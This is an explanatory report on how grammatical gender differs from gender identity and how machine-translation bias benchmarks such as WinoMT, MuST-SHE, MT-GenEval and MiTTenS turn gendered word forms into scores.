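# Grammatical gender and gender identity in tests of language technology for gender bias

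## What are grammatical gender and gender identity, and how are they related?

Gender bias in language technology is the tendency of programs that translate, answer questions or write text to treat people unequally according to gender. Researchers test for it mostly by looking at words. For example, they give a translation system an English sentence about a doctor and check whether the Spanish translation uses masculine or feminine forms. They also have language models (programs that predict text) continue a sentence, and record whether the models write "he" or "she". The field grew quickly from about 2015. Stańczak and Augenstein (2021), in *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing*, reviewed 304 papers and found that most treated gender as binary.

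Such a test records a property of words, but its readers usually want to know whether the system is fair to the people those words describe. The words and the people are connected, often closely, but a score for the words indicates how fairly the system treats people only to the extent that this connection holds.

English uses the word "gender" for both grammatical gender and gender identity, which obscures the difference between them. The word comes from Latin *genus*, "kind", and linguists used it for kinds of nouns. Stańczak (2023), in *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias*, dates its social meaning to the mid-1970s, when feminist scholars began using it for the social organisation of relations between the sexes. Today it also covers a person's own sense of who they are. Stańczak and Augenstein reserve "sex" for physical characteristics such as chromosomes and genitalia.

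### How agreement works

Grammatical gender is a system of noun classes marked by agreement, meaning that a noun's class affects the form of the articles, adjectives or verbs that go with it. The linguist Greville Corbett treats agreement as the sole test, writing in *Number of Genders* that a language has gender only if there is evidence for it outside the nouns themselves. In Russian, "lay" is *ležal* when a magazine lay on the table, *ležala* when it was a book and *ležalo* when it was a letter. The three sentences otherwise differ only in the noun, so the noun's class must determine the form of the verb.

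A noun's class depends on how other words in the sentence change with it, not on its own ending. *Djadja*, "uncle", ends in *-a* like many feminine nouns but takes the masculine verb. A language can also have separate words for males and females without having grammatical gender. Kanuri, spoken in Nigeria, has different words for "boy" and "girl", but no other word in the sentence changes with them, so Corbett counts it as a language without gender. English pairs such as "poet" and "poetess" are not evidence of grammatical gender for the same reason.

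*Systems of Gender Assignment*, by Corbett, explains that languages assign nouns to genders by meaning, form or a mixture of the two. Sex is the most common meaning used, but it is irrelevant for most nouns. The moon is feminine in French (*la lune*) and masculine in German (*der Mond*), but speakers of these languages don't think of it as a woman or a man. Stańczak gives the example of a sentence about a stork that built a nest. The German word for "stork" is masculine, so the article and adjective before it are masculine too (*ein schöner Storch*), and in Polish the verb "built" also takes a masculine form, even if the stork is female.

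When words refer to people, grammatical agreement can also mark the person's gender. *Gender in Danger?* (Bentivogli, Savoldi and colleagues, 2020) tests speech translation with sentences from TED talks, including "I was born and brought up in Mumbai". The English sentence doesn't indicate the speaker's gender, but an Italian woman would ordinarily say *Sono nata e cresciuta a Mumbai*, and an Italian man *Sono nato e cresciuto a Mumbai*. Italian participles in this construction agree with the subject, and because "I" has no gender of its own in Italian, the ending depends on the speaker. Every participle needs an ending, so a translator who knows nothing about the speaker must guess or find another wording. French requires this choice only for "born" (*je suis née* or *je suis né*), since everyone says *j'ai grandi* ("I grew up").

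So the *-a* of *nata* is ordinary agreement, but it also classifies a person by gender. Researchers can build tests on such endings because they are easy to check. These endings are also where it is easiest to go from describing grammar to describing a person without noticing.

### Gender in words and gender in expectations

A lot of later work on bias takes its vocabulary from *Toward Gender-Inclusive Coreference Resolution* (Cao and Daumé, 2019). Coreference resolution is the task of finding which words in a text refer to the same person or thing, such as whether "she" refers to the lawyer or the client. Cao and Daumé wanted to know which cues people and programs use for this, and found that earlier papers had grouped several of them together as "gendered words". They define grammatical gender much as Corbett does.

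Lexical gender is femaleness or maleness that is part of a word's meaning, as in "mother" or "Mrs.", whether or not the word refers to a real person. In "Every son loves his parents", "son" doesn't refer to a particular person, but the natural pronoun is still "his" because the word's meaning includes being male.

Referential gender is the gender that a linguistic form ascribes to the particular, real person it refers to, as "she" does in "she left". "Policeman" has referential gender when the speaker means a particular man across the street, but not in a remark about what every policeman ought to do. Because a speaker or program ascribes this gender, the ascription can be wrong.

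Social gender consists of the roles, traits and expectations that a society attaches to people as women, men or others, and is not a property of words. Many who hear "My cousin is a librarian" will picture a woman, although neither "cousin" nor "librarian" is female by meaning. Tests with occupations make use of such associations. The English sentence leaves the gender open, but the translation has to specify it. If the system uses *she*-forms for nurses and *he*-forms for engineers, it assigns referential gender based on a social expectation.

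Cao and Daumé write that linguistic categories of gender do not "even remotely" map one-to-one onto social ones. Some men who perform drag, for instance, go by "she" on stage and "he" off it, and the German noun for "girl" is neuter. The phrase overstates how often the categories differ, since Cao and Daumé themselves grant a "considerable correspondence" between feminine nouns for people and people whose social gender is female. But it seems right about individual cases, where one can't safely infer a person's social gender from linguistic form. Steriopolo and Steriopolo, in *The division of GENDER*, start from the correspondence. In their pyramid model, the grammatical gender of nouns for humans rests on social gender, which rests on the sex that others assume the person to have. They trace the mismatches to social roles, status and ideas of proper behaviour. The two accounts are compatible.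 If both are right, grammatical form will be a decent guide to people's gender on average, and its errors will mostly affect people who depart from what others assume.

Ackerman (2019), in *Syntactic and cognitive issues in investigating gendered coreference*, instead divides gender into grammatical, conceptual and biosocial gender. Conceptual gender is the gender that an observer infers and uses to classify someone. It is close to referential gender, but it is in the observer's mind rather than in the words. This explains why readers accept sentences such as "At the Halloween party, the cowgirl left his lasso in the kitchen" once they imagine a man in costume, because their idea of the person overrides the female word. Biosocial gender is broader and covers a person's gender role, outward presentation and own identity, whereas Cao and Daumé separate society's expectations from the person's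 own experience. Their finer division is more useful for judging bias tests, because a test of job stereotypes concerns what others expect of people, while a test of whether a system gets someone's pronouns right concerns what that person accepts.

### Three sorts of language

Languages differ in how much of this a translation has to express. Of the 256 languages in Corbett's sample, 144 have no grammatical gender, 50 have two genders, 26 have three, 12 have four and 24 have five or more. More than half of the 112 languages with gender therefore have more than two. A typical Bantu language has seven to ten, and Nigerian Fula has around twenty. Linguists often call the genders of such languages "noun classes". Corbett sees no real difference between a noun class and a gender, while Cao and Daumé reserve the term "noun class languages" for those whose classes do not correspond to women and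 men.

The two-way division into masculine and feminine is therefore a feature of particular languages, such as Italian, French and Spanish, rather than a general rule of grammar. German and Russian also have a neuter. However, Ackerman knew of no language whose grammar marks more than two *human* genders, even where the culture recognises more. Buginese, spoken by about five million people on Sulawesi in Indonesia, has separate nouns for five recognised genders, but other words do not change form to agree with them.

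English belongs to a small second group, in which only pronouns show gender. Whether this counts as grammatical gender depends on the definition. Corbett counts a pronoun's match with its noun ("the girl ... she") as agreement, and so lists English as a gender language, though an unusual one. Cao and Daumé follow the more common view that English has no grammatical gender, but note that linguists dispute this. Under either definition, only third-person pronouns show gender in English. Gaido, Savoldi and colleagues (2020) point out in *Breeding Gender-aware Direct Speech Translation Systems* that an English speaker's "I" therefore gives a translator no clue about which gendered endings to use in Italian.

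Papers on translation often call English a "natural gender" language because "he" and "she" are thought simply to follow a person's sex. The linguist Sally McConnell-Ginet rejects this label in *The Expression of Gender* (ed. Corbett, 2014). She notes that a speaker who talks about "any child" must choose a pronoun with no particular sex to go by, and that people call boats and cars "she". She concludes that English pronouns follow people's ideas about sex at least as much as sex itself, and prefers the term "notional gender". Some computational work has adopted the term. *Identifying Gender Stereotypes and Biases in Automated Translation from English to Italian* (2025) contrasts English, as a notional gender language, with Italian, where verbs, determiners and adjectives all carry gender and traditional grammar prescribes an "inclusive masculine" that remains controversial.

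A third group of languages has neither gender agreement nor gendered pronouns. Finnish has one word, *hän*, for "he" and "she", and Turkish has *o*. *Assessing Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (2018), a study of Google Translate, used Basque, Turkish, Bengali and Yoruba as gender-neutral source languages. In *Translate With Care*, Zahraei and Emami (2025) built a test from sentences in languages like these. One Finnish item mentions a Muslim king and a Christian queen, then says, *Hän on avulias ja ystävällinen*, "he or she is helpful and kind". The Finnish does not show which of the two is meant, so an English translator who writes "he" or "she" adds information that is not in the original.

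Languages without grammatical gender usually still have lexical gender, especially in words for family members. Finnish also has different words for king and queen, *kuningas* and *kuningatar*. In *The GENDER-GAP Pipeline*, Muller, Alastruey and colleagues (2023) used lexical gender to count gendered nouns in 55 languages, including Finnish and Turkish.

### Gender identity and expression

Gender identity is a person's own sense of their gender. Transgender people have a gender that differs from the sex they were assigned at birth, while cisgender people have one that corresponds to it. Non-binary people identify as neither a woman nor a man, or not solely as one of them. Some people's sense of gender shifts over time, and others have no gender or report no sense of one. Gender expression is how a person presents gender to others, through things such as dress, voice, name or pronouns. It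 may not match gender identity. For example, a transgender woman who has not told anyone that she is a woman may dress and speak as people expect of a man.

People disagree about whether everyone has a gender identity, how it relates to sex, and what weight laws and institutions should give it. Cao and Daumé adopt the principle of self-determination, by which each person is the final authority on their own gender identity, but others reject it. This report uses the term only in the descriptive sense given above. Someone who doubts that gender identity should count in law can still ask whether a test that counts pronouns measures it.

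Grammatical gender affects people most directly through misgendering, which is referring to a person with gendered words that do not fit that person's gender or accepted forms. Accepted forms are the linguistic forms by which a person accepts being referred to, whatever their gender identity. Anyone can be misgendered. For example, a cisgender woman is misgendered when her "I was born" is translated into Italian as *sono nato*, the masculine form. A test with only two categories can detect this error, but it has no correct answer for a speaker who accepts neither *nata* nor *nato*.

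Gaido and colleagues came to the idea of accepted forms because they needed to label more than 2,000 TED talks by the speaker's gender. They did not want to guess from voices, so they looked up the pronouns in each speaker's TED profile. They state that by "gender" they mean the speaker's accepted linguistic expression, not the speaker's identity. Half a year earlier, Bentivogli and colleagues, a team with four of the same members, had used data from the same collection of talks and written in their abstract that a sentence does not always contain clues to the "gender identity" of the people in it. The later wording is more careful, and the change shows how easily even specialists use one term for the other.

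Researchers commonly divide the harms of biased systems into two kinds, a distinction that Stańczak and Augenstein take from the scholar Kate Crawford. Representational harm occurs when a system demeans or stereotypes a group, or leaves it out. Allocational harm occurs when a system distributes opportunities or resources unjustly. Misgendering someone in a translation is a representational harm. Misgendering can also cause allocational harm, as in a case Cao and Daumé describe, where a program that reads résumés misses part of a candidate's work history because his pronouns changed when he transitioned.

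### Proxies and construct validity

Programs cannot observe a person's gender identity, nor can researchers determine it from a text. Social scientists have long had the same difficulty with other things they study, and *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought their vocabulary for it into computing. A construct is something researchers care about but cannot observe, such as a person's socioeconomic status. A proxy is something observable that they use in its place, such as income. Construct validity is the degree to which the resulting measurement captures what it is said to measure.

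Jacobs and Wallach express the income case as a simple model, in which *s* is a person's status, *i* their true income and *î* their recorded income. Anyone who infers status directly from the record assumes both that *s* = *i* and that *î* = *i*. Either assumption can be false while the other holds. A student with rich parents and no wages has a correct income record but a much higher status than that income implies. The British benefits system Universal Credit got monthly income wrong because it added up wages over a rolling month, so a person who received £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month, and lost benefits as a result. More accurate records would have fixed that error, but they would not make income a better measure of the student's status.

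Every study that uses pronouns or gendered nouns to learn about people makes the same two assumptions, that the words are recorded accurately and that they measure what the study is meant to measure. A researcher may copy a pronoun correctly from a speaker's profile, but the pronoun may still be a poor measure of the speaker's identity. It is a much better measure of which forms the speaker accepts in English. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) traces fairness-related harm to this kind of mismatch between what people claim to measure and what they do measure.

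Muller and colleagues acknowledge that social meanings of gender "are not readily accessible in text", so they count words such as "mother" and "man" as a proxy for social gender. By social gender they mean cultural norms and personal identity together, a wider construct than Cao and Daumé's. How good the proxy is depends on the conclusion one wants to draw from it. A shortage of feminine nouns in a collection of news articles is fair evidence that the articles mention women less often than men, but it provides no evidence about how many of the people in them are non-binary.

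## How do translation benchmarks turn gender into a score?

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a fixed scoring method that lets researchers compare systems. Benchmarks for gender in translation test systems on sentences about people and give the results as percentages. To calculate these, researchers observe word forms, such as the ending of a Spanish noun, and assume that these forms ascribe a gender to someone. WinoMT, MuST-SHE, MT-GenEval and MiTTenS each do this differently, which affects what counts as an error.

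### WinoMT

*Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer, 2019) introduced WinoMT, which combines two earlier tests of coreference resolution and has become one of the most widely used benchmarks of its kind. Each of its 3,888 English sentences mentions two people by occupation or role and uses a pronoun for one of them. The pronoun is masculine in 1,826 sentences, feminine in 1,822 and neutral ("they") in 240.

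For example, the sentence "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation" contains the word "her", and readers infer from the situation that it refers to the doctor. This inference is safe, since people agree on such sentences about 95% of the time. The expected gender of "doctor" is therefore feminine, while the nurse has no expected gender. Both people are invented, so there is nothing to know about the doctor's gender beyond the pronoun.

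The system under test translates the sentence into a language with grammatical gender. In Spanish it might produce either of these:

*La doctora le pidió a la enfermera que le ayudara con el procedimiento.*

*El doctor le pidió a la enfermera que le ayudara con el procedimiento.*

A program called fast_align then estimates which Spanish words correspond to which English ones, and so finds *la doctora* or *el doctor*. Next, a morphological analyser, which works out grammatical features from word forms, determines the noun's gender. Both steps involve guesswork, but only about words. The assumption about a person comes from the label, which is "male" or "female" rather than "masculine" or "feminine". Anyone who takes "female" to describe the doctor assumes that *la doctora* presents the doctor as a woman, which is how Spanish speakers would normally understand it.

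Finally, the scoring program compares the label with the expected gender. *La doctora* is correct and *el doctor* is an error. The program doesn't score the nurse's gender, so a translation with a female doctor and a male nurse (*al enfermero*) also counts as correct.

Stanovsky and colleagues summarise the results in three numbers:

Accuracy = sentences with the expected gender ÷ all sentences

ΔG = F1 (masculine) − F1 (feminine)

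ΔS = F1 (stereotypical) − F1 (anti-stereotypical)

F1 combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR ÷ (P + R). For the masculine, precision is the share of nouns labelled masculine that should be masculine, and recall is the share of nouns that should be masculine that are labelled masculine. A sentence is stereotypical if its pronoun matches the gender associated with the occupation in US labour statistics. A sentence that refers to a doctor as "her" is anti-stereotypical, so translating "the doctor" as the masculine *el doctor* lowers accuracy, masculine precision, and both the feminine and anti-stereotypical scores.

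The gaps are necessary because accuracy alone can hide a system's preference for one gender. Suppose a system uses the masculine for everyone in 100 "he" sentences and 100 "she" sentences. Its accuracy is 50%, about the same as if it had chosen each gender by coin toss. But its masculine F1 is 67 (precision 50%, recall 100%) and its feminine F1 is 0, so ΔG is 67 points. With coin tosses, ΔG would be about zero.

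The 2019 scores are out of date, but one result shows why ΔS is needed as well as ΔG. Microsoft Translator got 74.1% of the German sentences right, the best result for any system and language. Its ΔG was 0.0, but its ΔS was 30.2. It did equally well on masculine and feminine nouns overall, but much worse when the pronoun went against the stereotype.

In another experiment, Stanovsky and colleagues put "pretty" before the nouns for women and "handsome" before those for men. Google Translate's accuracy in Spanish rose from 53.1% to 63.5%. Since "her" already indicated the doctor's gender and "pretty" doesn't determine gender, the system was evidently relying more on word associations than on the sentence's meaning.

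### MuST-SHE

WinoMT's sentences are artificial and follow a few templates. Bentivogli and colleagues wanted natural language, so they built MuST-SHE from TED talks. MuST-SHE has 1,062 English-Italian and 1,074 English-French segments from 273 speakers. Each segment comes with its audio, an English transcript and a human translation, and contains at least one gender-neutral English word whose translation is masculine or feminine.

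In somewhat more than half of the segments, speakers talk about themselves and their words give no clue to their gender. The system receives a sound recording, and Bentivogli and colleagues treat the speaker's voice as the clue, which assumes that the voice reveals the speaker's gender. In the other segments, the clue is a word such as "she" or "mom", or a name such as "Paul". In about half of these, the speaker and the person spoken about differ in gender, which penalises systems that rely only on the voice.

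For each segment, a linguist wrote a second reference translation with only the gender marking swapped. When a speaker calls the inventor Dean Kamen "one of the great DIY innovators", the correct Italian has *uno dei più grandi innovatori* and the swapped version has *una delle più grandi innovatrici*. A second linguist independently wrote swapped versions, and the two linguists disagreed in about 11% of cases. All the disagreements were oversights, so even experts looking for gendered endings miss some.

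The two references allow two kinds of score. One uses BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality that compares the words and short phrases of a translation with those of a reference. Bentivogli and colleagues calculate BLEU against each reference and subtract one score from the other. Because the references differ only in gender marking, any difference between the scores comes from gender marking. But only about 2,000 of some 30,000 words carry gender, so they have little effect on BLEU. In 2020, a system that translated directly from audio and another that first transcribed the speech both had a difference of 1.8 points in Italian.

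The other score is the share of the gendered words that the system produces. Where the Italian should have been feminine, the direct system produced 34.2% of the correct forms and 24.0% of the swapped ones. For the masculine, the figures were 51.3% and 9.6%. The system that transcribed first did especially badly when women spoke about themselves, with 15.9% correct feminine forms and 34.5% masculine ones, as one would expect, because its translation component never received the audio.

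For about 40% of the gendered words, the direct system produced neither form, for instance because it chose a different word. Gaido and colleagues later excluded such cases and divided the number of correct forms by the total number of correct and swapped forms. With this calculation, the same system scores roughly 59% for the feminine and 84% for the masculine. MuST-SHE scores from different papers are therefore comparable only if they use the same denominator.

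### MT-GenEval

A system can correctly translate "nurse" as *la enfermera* because it noticed the word "she" or because it makes all nurses female. In *MT-GenEval*, Currey, Nădejde and colleagues (2022) addressed this with paired sentences. They took English sentences about people of one gender from Wikipedia and had annotators write a counterpart for the other gender. One sentence describes a woman scarred for life by her education under dour nuns, and its counterpart describes a man scarred for life by his education under dour monks. Professional translators then translated both sentences in each pair into eight languages. The test set has 300 pairs for each language.

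Scoring requires no alignment or morphological analysis. If C is the set of words in the correct reference and S the set of words in the reference for the other gender, then the giveaway words are

U = S \ C,

meaning those in S but not in C. For the woman in the French example, U contains *il* ("he"), *éduqué*, *traumatisé* and *moines* ("monks"). A translation is wrong if it contains any word from U, and a pair is correct only if both of its translations are. A system that put everyone in the masculine would get half of the individual sentences right but none of the pairs.

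This method counts a translation's gender as correct if certain words are absent, but a translation can avoid those words and still get the gender wrong. MT-GenEval also has 1,100 items in which the clue to gender comes in an earlier sentence, and one of these concerns a male librarian who is run over by a car. The correct Spanish has *el bibliotecario* and *atropellado*, so a translation fails if it contains *bibliotecaria* or *atropellada*. *La* doesn't count as an error, because the correct version also contains *la biblioteca*. A system that wrote *la encargada de la biblioteca fue arrollada*, "the woman in charge of the library was run over", would turn the man into a woman and still pass.

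Currey and colleagues acknowledge that the metric has this weakness with synonyms. When they compared it with professional translators' judgements on 600 of these items, its F-scores were reasonably good, ranging from 0.80 for Hindi to 0.89 for Spanish. They could not validate it for the paired sentences because the human judges disagreed too much with each other.

The pairs can also be used to compare overall translation quality. Currey and colleagues subtract the BLEU score of the feminine versions from that of the masculine ones and call the result the gender quality gap. For three commercial systems in 2022, it averaged 9.6 points in favour of the masculine, though it was close to zero for Arabic. Wrong gender forms may explain some of this gap, but a German speaker who examined the sentences with the most extreme gaps found that most also differed in quality in other ways. One of the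 research team's own models translated "I wanted my father back" as "I wanted my father", which is nearly right, but turned "I wanted my mother back" into "I took care of my mother". The gender of every word was correct in both. A test that checked only endings would miss this error, which is arguably worse than a wrong article.

### MiTTenS

*MiTTenS* (Robinson, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2024) covers 26 languages with 13 sets of passages, some for translation out of English and some for translation into it. Human judges score the translations out of English. Translations into English are simpler to score. Robinson and colleagues chose passages with only one gendered person, so that a program can scan the output for pronouns such as "he" and "she" and compare them with the expected gender.

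Many passages use differences between languages. The Spanish sentence *Vino de inmediato cuando se enteró porque es una buena bibliotecaria* reveals only at the end that the librarian is a woman, but its English translation has to begin with "She came". Other passages are in languages such as Finnish, where the pronoun doesn't indicate gender and the system has to rely on a noun such as *isä* ("father") or *äiti* ("mother").

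Here researchers observe an English pronoun and assume that it refers to the person in the passage, which is fairly safe because each passage has only one gendered person. They also assume that the original determines the correct pronoun. Robinson and colleagues describe the errors as failures to reflect the "gender identity encoded in the source passage", but a Finnish passage of this kind contains a word with lexical gender, not a gender identity. Their wording is more careful elsewhere. They replaced "misgendering" with "gender mistranslation" after reviewers pointed out that "misgendering" means most to transgender and non-binary people, and they warn against using MiTTenS to measure the misgendering of non-binary people.

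In December 2023, all the systems tested did worse on passages that required "she" than on those that required "he". The overall scores were high but misleading. GPT-4 got 99.1% right overall, but only 66.7% for one combination of language, gender and type of passage.

### How reliable are the automatic labels?

All these scores depend on programs that identify gender from text and sometimes make mistakes. Stanovsky and colleagues had native speakers label samples of the translations. WinoMT's software agreed with them on 87% of the labels on average, while the speakers agreed with each other on 90%. Some of the software's errors occur because masculine and feminine forms can look the same in writing. Hebrew spells the masculine and feminine words for "baker" identically unless the writer adds vowel marks, and French and Italian shorten both the masculine and the feminine article to *l'*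 before a vowel.

For *Rethinking Gender Annotation for Bias Evaluation in Machine Translation*, Manna, Rescigno and Vanmassenhove (2026) had two language models, Llama 2 and TowerInstruct, translate 500 WinoMT sentences into Italian. A linguist labelled the gender of each occupation noun from the noun and its article alone. *Il professore* is masculine and *la direttrice* feminine, but *l'assistente* can be either, so its label is "unknown". About one in nine nouns got this label.

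WinoMT's software matched the linguist's judgement on 92% of Llama 2's translations and 88% of TowerInstruct's. Its F1 scores were between 0.91 and 0.95 for masculine and feminine nouns, but only 0.67 and 0.63 for "unknown". In 59% of its errors on TowerInstruct's translations, the noun had a gender that the software failed to detect.

WinoMT counts every "unknown" as an error by the translation system. If the English calls an assistant "she", *l'assistente* is a correct Italian translation and doesn't present her as a man, but it lowers the system's accuracy as much as a masculine noun would. A correct feminine noun also lowers accuracy if the software fails to identify its gender. WinoMT accuracy therefore depends partly on Italian vocabulary and on the software that identifies gender.

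Manna, Rescigno and Vanmassenhove also tried a language model, Qwen3-8B, as the labeller. It agreed with the linguist overall at a similar rate, 90% to 92%, but it tended to label nouns masculine or feminine when they were neither, even though its instructions offered a third category. In one case its reasoning was that *l'* stands for *la* and so *l'assistente* must be feminine, and in another that nouns in *-e* are typically feminine. Neither is a rule of Italian. Adding examples of unmarked nouns to the prompt helped only a little. A larger model might well do better.

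The benchmarks also differ in how they score a translation that avoids gendered forms. WinoMT counts it as an error. The later version of MuST-SHE accuracy excludes it from the calculation, and MT-GenEval counts it as correct because it contains none of the words that mark the wrong gender. A system that began to produce more neutral translations could therefore score lower on WinoMT and higher on MT-GenEval, even if it gave people the wrong gender just as often as before.

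One remedy is to record the English clue and the Italian form separately, as the guidelines for human annotators in *ConGA* (Rescigno, Vanmassenhove and Monti, 2026) do. Annotators tag each English word for a person as masculine, feminine or ambiguous according to context, and usually tag names as ambiguous. In the Italian text, they tag only words that visibly carry gender. In the paper's example, the Italian for "you're still dry, you're just being nice" has a feminine adjective for "dry" (*asciutta*) and a masculine one for "nice" (*bravo*), although both describe the same person. The English is tagged ambiguous, and the Italian adjectives are tagged feminine and masculine. A single gender tag for the person would hide this inconsistency.

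### Current results

The most detailed recent WinoMT results come from *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues, March 2026), a study of translation from English into Italian. It tested three decoder-only models, the type of language model behind today's chatbots. Llama 2 is a general model, TowerBase is Llama 2 trained further on multilingual text and translations, and TowerInstruct is TowerBase trained further to follow translation instructions. For comparison, the study also lists results for three older encoder-decoder systems, which process the source sentence in a separate component before translating it.

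Two measures supplement accuracy in translation benchmarks. *Are We Paying Attention to Her?* (Manna, Alishahi and colleagues, 2025) introduced Minimal Pair Accuracy, which scores WinoMT sentences in pairs. A system scores only if it gives the noun the correct gender both with "he" and with "she". Prior Bias is the share of masculine and feminine nouns that a model produces when the pronoun is "they". It has no correct value and shows only which gender the model defaults to.

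| Model | Accuracy | Masculine items | Feminine items | Minimal Pair Accuracy | Masculine nouns with "they" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 48.9% | 80.8% | 23.3% | 13.1% | 85.3% |
| TowerBase | 47.4% | 78.4% | 22.6% | 12.3% | 85.6% |
| TowerInstruct | 58.6% | 72.9% | 52.0% | 36.7% | 75.2% |
| OPUS-MT (older type) | 42.6% | 70.1% | 20.6% | 6.1% | – |
| NLLB-200 (older type) | 57.0% | 79.6% | 41.8% | 30.2% | – |
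| mBART (older type) | 60.9% | 83.2% | 46.5% | 38.5% | – |

These accuracies are percentages of all 3,888 sentences, including the 240 "they" sentences, none of which counts as correct. This follows from Llama 2's results for masculine and feminine items, which amount to about 1,900 correct sentences, or 48.9% of 3,888. The same calculation works for all six models. A system that translated every "he" and "she" sentence correctly would therefore score 94%, and one that made every noun masculine would score 47%. Llama 2 and TowerBase score barely above 47%. Their Minimal Pair Accuracy is also well below the 25% expected from random guessing, because they keep giving the same noun the same gender whatever the pronoun.

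TowerInstruct is clearly better, but its gains are uneven. It scored 29 points higher than Llama 2 on feminine items and 8 points lower on masculine ones. Manna and colleagues found some correlational evidence of what changed inside the models. Certain components of TowerBase already gave more weight to the word "she" than those of Llama 2 did, but its translations improved only after the instruction training that produced TowerInstruct.

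The software found no gender in 9.4% of Llama 2's translations and 12.8% of TowerInstruct's. Even if all of those TowerInstruct translations were correct, its accuracy would be only about 71%, so unreliable labels can't explain most of its errors. But unreliable labels could easily explain a difference of two or three points between systems, such as that between TowerInstruct and mBART.

The three decoder-only models have seven billion parameters each and are far weaker than the best models of late 2026, so we can't infer from their scores how the stronger models would do. There are some signs that larger models have had similar problems. Manna and colleagues show that in September 2025 ChatGPT still used the masculine *il contadino* for a farmer who offers someone apples "because she had too many of them", but this one sentence doesn't show how often such errors occur.

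*Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025) reports MuST-SHE accuracy for speech translation into Spanish, French and Italian, calculated by the later method. One system got 77% to 81% of the feminine forms right and 91% to 94% of the masculine forms. Another got 39% to 50% of the feminine forms right and 73% to 77% of the masculine forms.

*Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (2026) includes a stronger model, GPT 5, in its tests on a version of WinoMT for translation from Basque, which has no grammatical gender. All the models favoured masculine nouns for occupations in both Spanish and French. Because the Basque sentences do not indicate gender, the study compares the translations with labour statistics. GPT 5's choices correlated moderately with the share of women and men in each occupation (r = 0.49 for Spanish and 0.42 for French). Even a perfect correlation would not show that any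 single translation was right, because the statistics describe a whole occupation and each sentence is about one person in it.

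## Why do researchers limit gender to masculine and feminine?

Researchers who build these tests generally know that some people are neither women nor men, and often say so in the same papers. They have reasons for using two categories anyway, and translating "I was born in Mumbai" into Italian shows those reasons at their strongest. If a woman says the sentence and the system writes *sono nato* instead of *sono nata*, it has chosen the wrong ending. Anyone can identify this error without a theory of gender, knowing only which forms the speaker goes by. Researchers also already have reference translations with both endings, programs that recognise the endings, and scores from earlier systems for comparison. The error matters because systems make it much more often with women than with men.

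For other sentences, languages and speakers, some of these reasons hold up better than others.

### Grammar that requires a choice

Rescigno and colleagues write in the ConGA guidelines that Italian agreement forces a system to choose between masculine and feminine forms "even when the source text is neutral". Currey and colleagues define gender accuracy as how accurately a translation reflects the gender of the people in the input, and they count only cases where the English text makes that gender explicit. Such a test checks that a form in the translation agrees with a cue in the source, much as another test might check that plurals stay plural.

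But Italian requires the choice only for some words. One ConGA sentence is about women who learn to think that they are overreacting, or being too sensitive or unreasonable. In the Italian, *reattive* ("overreacting") is feminine, but *sensibili* and *irragionevoli* have the same form for women and men, so the annotators leave them untagged. As a rough measure of how common this is, the English sentences in ConGA mention 1,023 people or groups, and TowerInstruct's translation has no matching gendered word for 488 of them (48%). For mBART the number is 493. Some of these cases are probably mistranslations, but Rescigno and colleagues say that Italian tags are missing mainly because Italian usually omits subject pronouns.

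Professional translators find neutral wordings too. Currey and colleagues told theirs not to mark gender where it would sound unnatural. In MT-GenEval's development data, which is meant for improving systems rather than testing them, 15% of the Hindi reference translations and 11% of the Italian and Spanish ones carry no gender, although the English does. "Many of her short stories have been broadcast on BBC Radio 4" begins in Spanish with *Muchos de sus relatos cortos*, as it would if the English had "his". In the other five languages, every reference marks gender. The test set contains no neutral references in any language, because Currey and colleagues admitted only sentences whose translations mark gender. That is sensible for a test of agreement, but the test can't show how often translators have to choose a gender.

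Even where the reference translation has a gendered word, another wording may not need one. Gaido and colleagues read outputs in which their speech translation systems had not produced the expected word. About a third were wrong translations, and the rest were fluent and kept the meaning. Where a woman says that skiing paralysed her, the reference has *mi ha lasciato paralizzata*, with a feminine participle. The systems had not been built to avoid gender, but they wrote *mi paralizzò*, which has no gendered ending.

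Languages differ in how many job titles have the same form for men and women. In *Measuring Gender Bias in Job Title Matching for Grammatical Gender Languages*, García-Sardiña, Fabregat and colleagues (2025) used Google Translate to produce a "he" and a "she" version of English job titles. Of the 104 titles they used as search queries, 44 had identical versions in French, 29 in Portuguese (such as *analista de dados*, "data analyst"), 23 in Spanish and only 5 in German. They corrected only the Spanish by hand, so some of the French matches may be titles for which Google Translate failed to produce a feminine form.

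Icelandic fits the two-form model even less well. Its speakers generally use a masculine occupational noun for anyone, as *Social Bias in Multilingual Language Models* (2025) illustrates with *hjúkrunarfræðingur*, the usual word for a nurse of either sex. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026) criticises a translation test that pairs a masculine and a feminine Icelandic version of each sentence. Many of the feminine nouns are wrong or invented. Icelandic speakers can instead use feminine agreement on other words to show that a person is a woman, and neuter agreement to show that a person is non-binary. The test therefore requires pairs of nouns that often don't exist and leaves out neuter agreement.

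*Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language*, a study of translation to and from Basque, defends its use of two gender categories by saying that the choice "reflects the grammatical systems of the analysed languages". This is true of Spanish and French, but not of Basque, which has no grammatical gender, or of English, which the study also uses as a source language and which has singular "they".

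A better practice is to check whether the grammar marks gender instead of assuming the answer. For *EuroGEST* (2025), a test of stereotypes in language models, annotators judged whether the grammar of each sentence *must* indicate that the speaker is a man or a woman. They were told to expect no such sentences in some languages, and some but not all in others. They could also answer "other".

The argument from grammar therefore holds for *sono nata* and the many other sentences in which a participle or noun has two forms and the context requires one of them. It is weaker as a description of a whole language, and it doesn't justify a test counting a neutral wording as an error when the language allows it.

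### Describing words instead of guessing identities

Researchers who study only the words in a text don't have to guess people's gender identities, which the text doesn't contain. Two 2020 papers, by largely the same team, show what difference this makes.

In describing MuST-SHE, Bentivogli and colleagues write that the distinction between masculine and feminine forms "conflates with an actual distinction of sex". Their example is "a good teacher", which becomes *un bon enseignant* for a man and *une bonne enseignante* for a woman. They assume that grammatical form, sex and gender coincide, which also lets them treat a speaker's voice as a clue to the right ending. This assumption about people holds for most speakers, but French grammar does not guarantee it.

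Gaido and colleagues drop that assumption. They go by the forms speakers accept for themselves in English, not by identity, and say that speakers "would want their translations to conform to" those forms. So if a speaker's profile says "she", the correct translation uses the feminine ending, even if her voice is deep.

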